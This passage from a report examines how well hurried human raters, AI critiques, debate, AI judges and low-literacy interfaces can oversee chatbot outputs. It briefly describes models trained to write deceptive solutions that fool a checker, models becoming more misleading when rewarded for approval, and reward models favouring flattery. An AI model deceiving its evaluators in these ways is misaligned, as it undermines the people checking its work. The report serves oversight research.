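3. Recalculate the answers, giving more weight to raters with better records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo judge the same large set of pairs. Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben and Cleo are each right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The company sees only that Ana agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, while Ben and Cleo agree with each other on 52%.

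With only three raters, the accuracies follow directly from these figures. If p is a rater's accuracy, let a = 2p − 1, so that a is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Two raters with unrelated mistakes agree with probability (1 + a₁a₂)/2. The agreement rates therefore give a₁a₂ = 0.16 for Ana and Ben, 0.16 for Ana and Cleo, and 0.04 for Ben and Cleo. Ana's a is then √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8, an accuracy of 90%, and the same calculation gives 60% for the other two.

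Each vote then gets the weight ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.2 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben and Cleo. Ana's vote now decides the result even when Ben and Cleo both disagree with it, and in those cases Ana is right 80% of the time. The weighted vote is right on 90% of all pairs, compared with 79% for a simple majority.

The method can even use deliberately wrong votes. A fourth contractor told Cox that they either chose at random or picked the worst output on purpose. Someone who is wrong 90% of the time gets a weight of −2.2, so the method counts their vote as evidence for the other answer.

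Now suppose that Ben and Cleo both always pick the longer answer, and that the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs. Everyone is as accurate as before, but Ben and Cleo now make the same mistakes.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Ben and Cleo always pick the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agreement with each of the others | 58% | 58% |
| Ben and Cleo's agreement | 52% | 100% |
| Ana's estimated accuracy (really 90%) | 90% | 58% |
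| Ben's and Cleo's estimated accuracy (really 60%) | 60% | 100% |

In the second case the weighting makes the data worse, because the two people who aren't reading then decide the result for every pair. A company can guard against this by estimating raters' reliability from pairs where the better answer is known, including some where it is the shorter one. It also helps to have several careful raters for each pair, but many datasets have only one. This was true of the collection that de Langis and colleagues drew their texts from, so agreement between raters couldn't be measured.

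Response times could supply some of the missing information, but a fast vote can mean either careless reading or an easy decision. De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging abnormally fast reading as possibly low in quality. Collecting another vote after a flag would be safer than discarding the first. Judging a rater on many tasks would be safer still, since someone who is equally fast on easy and hard pairs is probably not reading either.

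### Taking length out of the reward model

If evaluators' votes favour length, a developer can try to remove that preference from the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this by adding training examples. They took pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature, such as padding or jargon, had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to exaggerate the feature, and left the winning answer unchanged. Training on enough of these pairs should teach a reward model not to favour padding.

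Miscalibration, the share of test pairs on which the reward model disagreed with most people, fell on average from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no real loss on a standard benchmark. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon but only 3.4 for length, and it rose by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 for agreement with the user. The reward models already favored lists about as much as people did, so training them to penalize lists moved them away from people's preferences.

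Newer reward models can overcorrect for length in the same way. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words and a padded correct one of about 477. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often at either length. An older model preferred the correct answer far more often when it was padded. Several of the newest preferred it less often when it was padded, and sometimes chose the short wrong answer instead. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently went too far.

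Fein and colleagues correct such models by changing their internal activity. They average that activity over padded correct answers, subtract the average for short correct answers, and treat the difference as the direction that represents length. They then remove the activity's component in that direction before the model calculates a score. This narrowed the gap in both kinds of model. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, their average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same technique reduced a bias against answers that begin by admitting uncertainty, but it couldn't stop the models from favouring answers that agree with the user's mistakes without also making them reject correct suggestions.

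A correction can also fix a length problem while making other problems worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), a team that shares members with the previous one, trained a small Llama model with a penalty for every token it wrote. The table compares training with no penalty to training with the largest penalty.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an answer | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
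| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the training had succeeded. Training without the penalty caused none of the damage. The likely reason is that hedging adds length, so a model trained to be brief drops phrases such as "I'm not certain, but". Many reward models also prefer answers without such phrases.

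This trade is bad for human oversight because, as Hosking and colleagues found, evaluators are less likely to notice errors when a response sounds confident. Evaluators might be better off with a wordy chatbot that admits its doubts than with a concise one that doesn't.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a real correction from one that moves the problem to another feature, because the result depends on what the chatbot writes after training. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none was reported with enough evidence to tell which kind it was. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different chatbots, or to select among their outputs, and then measuring length, confidence and flattery along with accuracy. This takes more work than running a benchmark, but it would make a 15-point loss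 of accuracy hard to miss.

Correcting for length cannot add information that the votes did not contain. It might stop the long mould answer from beating the short one, but if every evaluator missed the vinegar, the corrected reward model still has no basis for giving a lower score to a three-sentence answer that recommends it.

### Whose votes does screening remove?

People who read poorly use chatbots too, and screening them out of the rater pool removes their preferences along with their mistakes. Suppose 90% of weak readers and 40% of strong readers prefer a plain answer to a detailed one, and weak readers make up 30% of the pool. The plain answer wins with 55% of the votes. If a reading test removes the weak readers, the plain answer loses with 40%, and the chatbot learns to give detailed answers, which only 10% of weak readers prefer.

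Supporters of screening can reply that a vote expresses a preference only if the voter understood the options. Someone who votes for the mould answer without noticing the vinegar isn't expressing a preference for advice that produces chlorine gas. Weak readers are also less likely to notice the danger when a chatbot gives them the same advice, so they have the most to gain from raters who catch it.

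Both arguments are right about different questions. Whether bleach and vinegar are safe to mix is a matter of fact, so evaluators who can't tell should have no say in it. But weak readers know things a lawyer doesn't about whether an answer is clear, patronising or useful to someone with little schooling, which is partly a matter of preference. A single vote for "the better answer" combines judgments of fact and preference. A company could instead have tested readers or experts check accuracy first, then ask a much broader group to judge the clarity, tone and usefulness of the answers that pass.

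Judgements of harm depend on both how a rater understands the request and what they consider acceptable, and the two are hard to separate. Filtering can noticeably change the results, as it did with the harm labels in Ghafouri and colleagues' data. For these judgements, it makes sense to check that each rater has understood the request before asking for a score, instead of excluding people by a general test.

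Statistical correction has the same problem, though it is harder to see. The Dawid–Skene method assumes that every item has one right answer, so it will classify a minority with unusual tastes as unreliable and give their votes less weight. Expert checks also penalize unusual tastes. Repeated pairs compare raters only with themselves, which is a good reason to prefer them for questions of taste, even though they don't detect skimming.

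Little data exists on how much screening changes the make-up of a rater pool. The participants who passed de Langis and colleagues' screening were 80% white, 11% black and 3% Asian, with an average age of 39. But there are no matching figures for the people who were screened out, so we can't tell whether screening changed the pool's make-up.

The OECD's results allow a rough estimate of how a literacy test would change a pool in which half the applicants have degrees and half stopped after secondary school. An accurate test that removes only people with low literacy would exclude 13% of the first group and 30% of the second, so the share without degrees would fall only slightly, from 50% to about 45%. Requiring a degree would exclude everyone in the second group and still admit the 13% of graduates with low literacy.

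A stricter test would have a larger effect, especially on immigrants. If literacy scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 60 points, a Level 3 cut-off would admit about 43% of native-born applicants but only 22% of immigrants who speak another language at home. If those immigrants made up 10% of applicants, they would make up about 5% of raters. Many of the people excluded may read very well in their first language, so a company that wants their views could test them and give them answers in that language.

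## Can AI help make a quick check reliable?

Screening and statistical correction don't reduce how much evaluators have to read, but an AI assistant could. For the mould answer, it could point to the fifth paragraph and explain why adding the vinegar is dangerous. The evaluator would then look up one claim instead of studying six paragraphs.

This saves time only if the evaluator skips the rest, and so trusts the assistant to have found everything important. Since 2022, researchers have tested several kinds of AI help, mostly with competent readers and often without a deadline.

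### Critiques that point to the flaw

The simplest kind of help is a model's critique of the output. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list the flaws in summaries of stories and articles. An average reader would need roughly six to twelve minutes to read each source text, and the instructions told people to read only as much as they needed. In one version of the task, people also saw up to eight critiques from a model and could adopt any with a click.

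Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted on purpose. People found it 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with critiques, which is still less than half. The share of their complaints that the summary's writer considered valid hardly changed (73% without critiques, 71% with them), so they weren't just complaining more. They had no time limit, and they took slightly longer with critiques because they wrote more.

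*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI critiques help people review code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and the researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to find them. Each of its comments quotes the code it refers to, so a reviewer can go straight there. Contractors who started from these comments wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone. These weren't quick checks, though. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review.

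A second test in the same paper comes closer to ordinary rating work. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, someone reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they found such a problem in 6% of cases.

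Part of this gap must come from selection, because the first group contained only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some reviewers may also have believed an unjustified complaint. But selection is useful in itself when reading time is scarce. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain a serious fault, and a critic flags eight of those along with nine sound answers. An evaluator with 100 minutes could spend one minute on every answer, or almost six on each of the 17 flagged ones. Six minutes is enough to read a 500-word answer and look up a claim or two. However, no human would check the two faulty answers that the critic missed.

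When McAleese and colleagues made their critic report more problems, it also invented more, and they didn't know which balance would help raters most. Saunders and colleagues found signs that models can recognise some bad answers without being able to describe what is wrong with them. So when a critic reports no problems, that is only weak evidence that the answer is sound.

### Debate, and why its results differ

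In debate, the evaluator reads two opposing arguments instead of the whole text. One AI might defend the mould answer, and its opponent would quote the line about vinegar and explain the danger. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

The first tests on hurried readers were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of around 5,000 words, which takes an average reader about 21 minutes to read. Workers sometimes saw only the story, sometimes the story with short quotations supporting each possible answer, and sometimes the story with both the quotations and human-written arguments. The quotations raised accuracy, but adding the arguments didn't raise it further.

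The workers may have had too much to read. Two full-length arguments with the usual number of quotations would total about 380 words, slightly more than an average reader can finish in 90 seconds. Adding the arguments raised the median response time by only three seconds, from 54 to 57, so most workers probably skimmed or ignored them.

The method still didn't help when the judges were better and had more time. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, kept the best 16 of 32 freelance judges, allowed them up to five minutes per judgement and let each side rebut the other. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and about 72% of the time when they also had the arguments, a difference small enough to be chance.

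Later results are more favourable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews two studies in which only the debaters could read the source text. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat advice from a single expert. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But when judges can see everything the debaters see, debate doesn't consistently beat answering the question directly.

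Carro and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own with 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words each, so a whole debate took about two and a half minutes to read.

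Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who consulted a single AI adviser, which argued for one answer whether or not it was true, fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Judging from these percentages, the first group had only about 92 judges and the second about 80. With so few people, the debate group's final score isn't clearly better than chance, and that group had started unusually low. When the researchers added the judges who had read debates in another experiment, the combined score was 61.3%, which is much harder to explain by luck. The most confident quarter or so of these judges were right 75% of the time.

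*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with a single adviser it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. For judges who already held mainstream views, accuracy fell by 7.5 points after they heard from a single adviser.

The experiments differ in what judges had without the debate. Parrish and colleagues' judges already had the story and well-chosen quotations, so the arguments could add little. Michael's and Khan's judges couldn't open the text, so they depended on the debaters for its contents. Many of Carro's judges started out wrong, so they had plenty of room to improve.

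The newer studies also compare debate with a weaker baseline. Carro's single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, and an ordinary AI assistant is wrong less often than that, so debate's advantage over an ordinary assistant is probably smaller. Time alone doesn't explain the mixed results, because Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debate with either 90 seconds or five minutes.

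None of these studies was designed to recruit weak readers. Carro and colleagues' judges, for example, were native English speakers with good records on Prolific. Weighing two arguments against each other is a Level 3 task on the OECD's scale, so people who struggle with the original text may struggle with the debate too. A critique is less demanding because it can explain what is wrong in one plain sentence.

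Carro and colleagues tested weaker AI judges. Google's small Gemma-3-4B answered 72% of the questions correctly before reading a debate and 48% afterwards. A small language model is a poor stand-in for a person with low literacy, but the result shows that a debate can make a weak judge less accurate.

### Smaller questions and checkable answers

Another approach is to break a large judgement into small ones. For the mould answer, the evaluator might be asked which products it tells people to mix and whether mixing them is safe. Someone at Level 1 could find the products in the answer and look up whether they are safe to mix. But the person or AI that writes the questions has to think of asking about mixing. If the questions covered only gloves and ventilation, the evaluator could answer them all and still miss the danger.

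*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split each difficult task into about nine parts and proposed an answer to each. It referred the parts where it had low confidence, about a fifth of the total, to people, then assembled a final answer. This didn't help on tasks about detecting deception. The model divided up the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

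Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that required searching for facts, but fell by 42 points on expert-level science. The test had only 122 tasks from eight collections, or about 15 per collection, so one task could move a figure by six or seven points. In the long-text collection, the model did nearly all the reading itself and referred only 0.5% of the parts to people, so the 25-point gain is poor evidence that people had become better at checking.

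Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school mathematics. They trained a small model to check solutions and rewarded a larger model for correct solutions that the checker accepted. They also trained the larger model to write wrong solutions that would fool the checker, which gave the checker practice at catching them. As training went on, people working under a time limit judged the honest solutions more accurately and the deceptive ones less accurately.

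The first result is encouraging because the evaluator reads only a clearer version of the answer, with no extra text. But the reward depends on knowing which solutions are correct, and an answer key provides that for school mathematics but not for most advice about mould. Wen and colleagues' models became more misleading when they were rewarded for approval without that knowledge.

### When people trust the help too much

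People learn to stop checking an assistant that is usually right. The largest recent test of this problem is *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on Prolific. The tasks included recognising unsafe plans for robots and working out whether a chatbot was lying. Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from a Claude Sonnet model, each with a short reason, in random order and without the model's confidence. A third group worked through the task in parts that a Gemini model had mostly filled in.

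The table gives the accuracy of the most common answer among three people.

| | No help | Suggested answers | Task in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Tasks that the AI got wrong | About 36–37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe robot plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. They also judged more unsafe plans to be safe, 18.8% with suggested answers compared with 10.3% without help. Even when the right answer was listed below a wrong top suggestion, people rarely picked the right answer. They did so 11% of the time on the lie-detection tasks.

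The researchers collected the three sets of judgements in separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the drop. On two of the eight collections, the assistants also lacked the web search that the AI had when the researchers measured its own accuracy. Still, the drop is large and appears with both kinds of help.

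Their figures allow a rough calculation of when help pays. Suggested answers raised people's accuracy by 7.3 points on tasks that the AI got right and lowered it by 16.1 points on those it got wrong. If p is the share that the AI gets right, the overall change is

change in accuracy = 7.3p − 16.1(1 − p)

This is zero when p is about 69%, the break-even point. The AI was right on 65.3% of the tasks, slightly below that point, which predicts the small loss in the table. When the task was split into parts, the break-even point was about 56% and the AI used there was right 63% of the time, so overall accuracy rose.

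If the AI were more accurate, say right 95% of the time, and the gains and losses stayed the same size, its suggested answers would raise people's overall accuracy by about six points. But people would still catch only about one in five of the AI's errors, compared with more than one in three on their own. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would conclude that the help was working, although catching those errors is the main reason to have people check.

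Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. When people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the model itself answered correctly and by 5 points on those it got wrong. The 5-point rise could be due to chance.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, looked for a kind of AI help that people wouldn't trust too much. Their raters checked single sentences from Gemini's answers and could do as much online research as they liked. In the first experiment, they checked about 25 sentences an hour.

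An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences. Only one significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3% for individual raters. It showed the AI's search results and selected quotations from web pages, but not its reasoning or verdict. Raters given this help did better than unaided ones when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better still when the AI was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was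 wrong. Showing the AI's arguments for both verdicts, as in a short debate, made no clear difference either way.

With nine kinds of help to compare, one result this strong would turn up by luck perhaps one time in five. Quotations also no longer helped in a later round, when raters had more experience and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen to 82.7%. In that round, showing everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, made raters less accurate.

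Practice may also explain part of the paper's best result. Combining the AI with raters who saw quotations gave 91.3% accuracy, two points more than combining it with unaided raters. But those unaided raters had worked in the first round. In the later round, combining the AI with experienced, unaided raters gave 90.3%.

Even so, the finding fits what Parrish and colleagues saw three years earlier, when quotations helped hurried readers but arguments didn't. In both cases, the useful part of the help was pointing people to the source and letting them draw their own conclusions. Jain's system also guaranteed that each quotation appeared on the web page, although the page could be wrong. But a weak reader still has to understand the quotation, and a sentence from a chemistry website may be harder to read than the answer it is meant to check.

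### Help against the clock

Most of these experiments let people take their time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents about a polluted town and write an essay on whether it should accept the polluter's offer. A chatbot that had all the documents was available to some people from the start, to some only in the last third of the time, and to others not at all.

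With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. Those who could use it only in the first third scored 3.80 on average, compared with 2.75 for those without it. But with 30 minutes, people who began on their own tended to write better essays. Those who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. The groups rated their own critical thinking about the same, so they apparently didn't notice the effect.

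The essay score mainly counts valid arguments from the documents, and a chatbot can supply those in seconds. A hurried person may therefore have repeated its arguments without weighing them. That is acceptable in an essay but defeats the purpose of a second opinion on an AI's work. The experiment didn't involve rating AI outputs, so it supports this concern only indirectly.

A common suggestion for reducing over-reliance is to have people judge for themselves before they see any help. Shi and colleagues propose testing this. The results with 30 minutes support the idea, because people who started alone kept more of the benefit of reading. But with 10 minutes, those who had to wait for the chatbot did worse than those who had it immediately. Judging first uses the time that the help was meant to save, so it suits evaluators who have time to read anyway.

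These studies offer little evidence that AI help saves time. Saunders and colleagues found no time savings, and Shi and colleagues report cases where completion times rose substantially without a consistent gain in accuracy. So far, AI help seems more likely to improve a slow check than to make a quick one reliable.

### Leaving the reading to an AI judge

A developer may replace the hurried reader with an AI judge. The judge has an advantage over many human evaluators because it can read every paragraph of the mould answer in seconds and current models can explain what sodium hypochlorite is.

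AI judges agree with people fairly often. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five of them with people's recorded choices on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. The best set-up agreed with people 71% of the time, while chance would give about 36% because the judge could also declare a tie. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash and cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison. The model scored both answers against a rubric and reasoned step by step, then repeated this with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts differed, the result was a tie.

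71% isn't low by human standards. In de Langis and colleagues' study, people matched the original raters' choices 59% of the time, with only two options to choose from. But agreement with people is a doubtful goal when those people may have skimmed, because an AI judge that copied hurried raters perfectly would also copy their mistakes.

Soumik also measured which answers the judges favour when the content is the same. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. In another set, the answers differed only in formatting, such as headings and lists. A score of +0.44 means the judge chose the longer or more formatted answer 44 percentage points more often than the other.

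| AI judge | Preference for the longer version | Preference for the formatted version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With so few pairs, the small negative scores could easily be chance, but those around +0.4 could not. The people who rejected padding in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment would score about −0.33 on the same scale, although they judged different texts. The judges do respond to content, however. When Soumik cut answers short so that the longer version really was more complete, all five judges preferred it at least 88% of the time.

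Formatting had a stronger effect than length on every judge but Llama. Two people who looked at 30 of the formatting pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A developer can reduce this problem by removing the formatting before the judge sees the answers. Padding is harder to remove, so it makes sense to test each judge for length bias before using it. All five models are more than a year old, and newer ones may have different preferences.

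Help designed for people doesn't reliably improve AI judges either. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although chance could just barely explain that drop.

### The checks that people keep

The best practical reason to keep both people and AI judges is that they make different mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' data, unaided people were right and the Claude model wrong on 12.7% of the tasks, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right 78% of the time, compared with 65% for the model alone. Adding a second AI model would help less than adding a person would, because the Claude and Gemini models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's.

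However, nobody has found a dependable way to know which source to believe. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even with the best rule for each, the results averaged 0.3 points lower than using only the better of the two sources. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 points over the AI alone, too little to rule out chance. Jain and colleagues did better, probably because their fact-checker's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy.

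Even with a well-informed confidence score, many errors never reach a person. Jain's AI made about 236 mistakes in 1,918 sentences. About 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences sent to raters. The other 125 were in sentences the AI was confident about, which no rater would have seen, so even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5%.

To find an AI judge's confident mistakes, people have to check some of its confident verdicts. In Jain's data, about 8% of the confident verdicts were wrong, so a careful check of 100 random ones would have found about eight errors. If an AI judge is wrong about 10% of the time overall, a random sample of 400 outputs is enough to estimate its error rate to within about three percentage points.

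The people who check this sample have to read it properly. At 15 minutes per output, 400 outputs take 100 hours. In that time, people could look at 6,000 outputs for a minute each. But if they caught only 45% of the errors, as Saunders and colleagues' participants did with planted flaws even with help, they would estimate a true error rate of 10% at about 4.5%, give or take half a point. Their estimate would be more precise than one from 400 outputs, but it would be less than half the true rate.

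## Which designs suit overseers with low literacy?

Most AI assistance for evaluators gives them more to read, such as a critique, a quotation or a debate. This does little for people with low literacy, who may already be struggling to read the answer itself. Excluding them would lose their judgment of whether advice is clear and usable. The alternative is to redesign the task so that it needs little or no reading.

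Health researchers and designers of phone services have worked for decades on designs for people who read poorly. Few of them studied AI outputs, but they measured what these people can do with recorded speech, pictures and simpler text.

### Spoken questions

Since the 1990s, survey researchers have used audio computer-assisted self-interviews, in which people hear recorded questions through headphones and answer on a touchscreen or keypad. *Audio computer-assisted self-interviewing (ACASI) may avert socially desirable responses about infant feeding* describes 80 mothers who answered this way. Those with primary schooling took 25 minutes and 46 seconds on average, ten seconds less than those with secondary schooling. Sixty-four mothers used the key that repeats a question, nearly all only a few times, so a replay button adds little time.

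The mothers' schooling made no significant difference to how well they managed, but the groups were small. About a third of those with primary schooling and a quarter of those with secondary schooling could not answer a question.

A randomised trial in rural South Africa was less encouraging. For *The impact of self-interviews on response patterns for sensitive topics*, Harling, Gumede and colleagues (2017) asked 340 adults about their sexual behaviour. Those who answered on a tablet, with or without audio, took significantly longer than those who talked to an interviewer and left more questions unanswered. Most adults under 50 in this area had attended secondary school, so self-interviews might work less well where fewer people have.

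But people who answered alone also admitted to more behaviour that others might disapprove of. Evaluators may likewise find it easier to tell a machine than a company's employee that an answer confused or insulted them.

Speech also lets people work in their own language. According to the OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy*, migrants make up 38% of the slow and inaccurate readers among adults with low skills, and more than 80% in Norway and Sweden. Many of them might understand a spoken answer in their first language.

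People who hear a question read aloud still have to enter an answer. That takes some literacy, and colours or symbols don't fully solve the problem, according to *A Web-Based Audio Computer-Assisted Self-interview Application With Illustrated Pictures*. In a Kenyan survey, *Intra-grade variability in educational and psychosocial competencies of school going adolescent girls*, girls heard the possible answers and touched the colour assigned to the one they wanted, so they had to remember which colour meant what. The health app in *Usability of a Novel Mobile Health iPad App by Vulnerable Populations* shows one question per screen, and a narrator reads out the chosen answer so the person can notice a mistake.

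Even careful design doesn't work for everyone. *A Mobile Patient-Reported Outcome Measure App With Talking Touchscreen* describes a Dutch questionnaire that ten people with low literacy helped to design. It uses video, photographs, speech and large touch areas, and Dutch patients liked it. *Usability of the Turkish Translation of the Dutch Talking Touch Screen Questionnaire* reports that patients with a Turkish background had less education and less experience with tablets, and that some of them felt they could never complete the Turkish version, however much the designers improved it. A project that wants such people's judgement needs a human helper as well as an app. For others, extra training may be enough, and *Evaluating audio computer assisted self-interviews in urban south African communities* recommends it for people likely to find the method hard.

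### Interfaces without text

Medhi, Patnaik and colleagues (2011), in *Designing Mobile Interfaces for Novice and Low-Literacy Users*, asked 58 people in Bangalore who could read little or nothing to carry out a banking transaction on a phone. Nobody succeeded with text menus, 72% succeeded with a spoken dialogue, and everyone succeeded with pictures.

The spoken version was quicker for those who finished. Men took about three and a half minutes on average and women about seven, and both groups needed around four prompts from the researchers. With the picture version, people took about 13 minutes and needed 13 or 14 prompts, largely because they were afraid of breaking the phone by pressing a key.

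Some of those who gave up on the spoken version didn't know banking terms such as "account summary". Others thought the recording was a person and kept saying "What, Sir?" to it. All seven people who had used an automated voice service before finished the task, compared with six of the other 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a spoken rating task should begin with a demonstration and a practice item. They are a rough guide at best, because people in 2026 have more experience with phones than the participants did, and because a hidden person, rather than software, recognized the speech in the experiment.

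The picture design grew out of earlier work that Medhi Thies, Sagar and Toyama developed with domestic workers in three Bangalore slums and described in *Text-free User Interfaces for Illiterate and Semi-literate users*. They wanted first-time users to need no help, and people who needed 13 prompts were still far from that goal.

In a second experiment, Medhi and colleagues had 13 health workers and hospital staff, all literate, report patients' symptoms by phone. The error rate was 4.2% of entries on electronic forms, 4.5% in coded text messages and 0.45% when participants spoke to a live operator, who confirmed each answer. The only error in the live calls was the operator's. On the forms, community health workers made errors in 7.6% of entries, compared with 1.3% for hospital staff.

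Of the 26 errors, 12 could have harmed a patient, and an expert looking only at the data could have spotted just one of those 12. A wrong choice from a list looks like any other choice in the data, and so does a mistaken "yes" in a rating app. This is a strong reason for the app to repeat each answer aloud before accepting it.

Pictures can also replace written answers, but they work better for extremes than for small differences of opinion. *Pictorial Assessment of Health-Related Quality of Life* describes a questionnaire that was meant to have a drawing for every level of health. Its designers could draw excellent and poor health but not the difference between good and fair, so they used pictures for the two ends and circles in between. In *Measuring affective symptoms of depression in aphasia*, people who had lost some of their ability to use language liked faces as answers but thought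 more than five were too many, and they found scales that mixed words, numbers and pictures confusing.

Other projects have used thumbs, or cups filled to different levels. *A scoping review of the use of visual tools* counted 13 studies that never tested whether such scales measure the same thing as established questionnaires. Even a scale that people like using can produce answers that mean something different from what the researchers assume. For rating AI outputs, three large buttons for "yes", "no" and "don't know" seem safer than a picture version of the eight-point scale that some raters use.

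### Judging AI answers by phone in India

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) describes a large phone-based evaluation of AI, which collected about 90,000 human judgements of 30 language models in ten Indian languages. The evaluators worked for Karya, an Indian data company that focuses on rural and marginalised communities. For each language, the models answered five questions about health, five about money and ten about local culture, such as why film stars rise in politics in neighbouring states but not in Karnataka.

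The workers did two tasks on their smartphones. In one, they chose the better of two answers or declared a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. In the other, they scored a single answer on language, quality and whether it contained invented facts. The researchers limited answers to 300 words. Each item took about five minutes and paid 10 rupees, which comes to 120 rupees an hour.

Agreement was fairly good, with a Fleiss' kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.54 for comparisons and 0.49 for single answers. When pairs appeared again in the opposite order, the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time. However, some of the weaker models produced gibberish, so many choices were probably easy.

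Giving reasons aloud suits people who write slowly, and it makes skimming harder to hide because a supervisor can hear whether the worker mentions anything from the answer. But the workers still had to read the answers themselves, and Watts and colleagues didn't record their education or reading ability. The project shows that a workforce drawn partly from rural India can judge AI answers on a phone after some training, but not that people with low literacy could do so.

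Three workers per language described their experience. Most found comparisons easier than scoring, and some found the idea of invented facts tricky. Checking for invented facts meant searching online, which required the reading that the design was supposed to avoid.

Other projects rely on better-educated evaluators. For *IndicTalk* (2026), a collection of conversations in nine Indian languages, graduate students rated 180 conversations. In every language except Hindi, they scored conversations in the language's own script higher than those in Roman letters. Using speech instead of text would make the choice of script irrelevant. A student may be able to tell whether Odia sounds natural without knowing whether a farmer could follow it.

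Recruiting by phone leaves some people out. In *Please speak in Hindi*, a 2026 study of 101 rural adults in north India, 84% of the men but only 56% of the women owned a smartphone, and ownership was probably higher in the sample than in the surrounding population. A project that relies on people's own phones would get most of its feedback from men, even on advice about pregnancy. Lending phones is one way to correct this.

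### Does plain language help?

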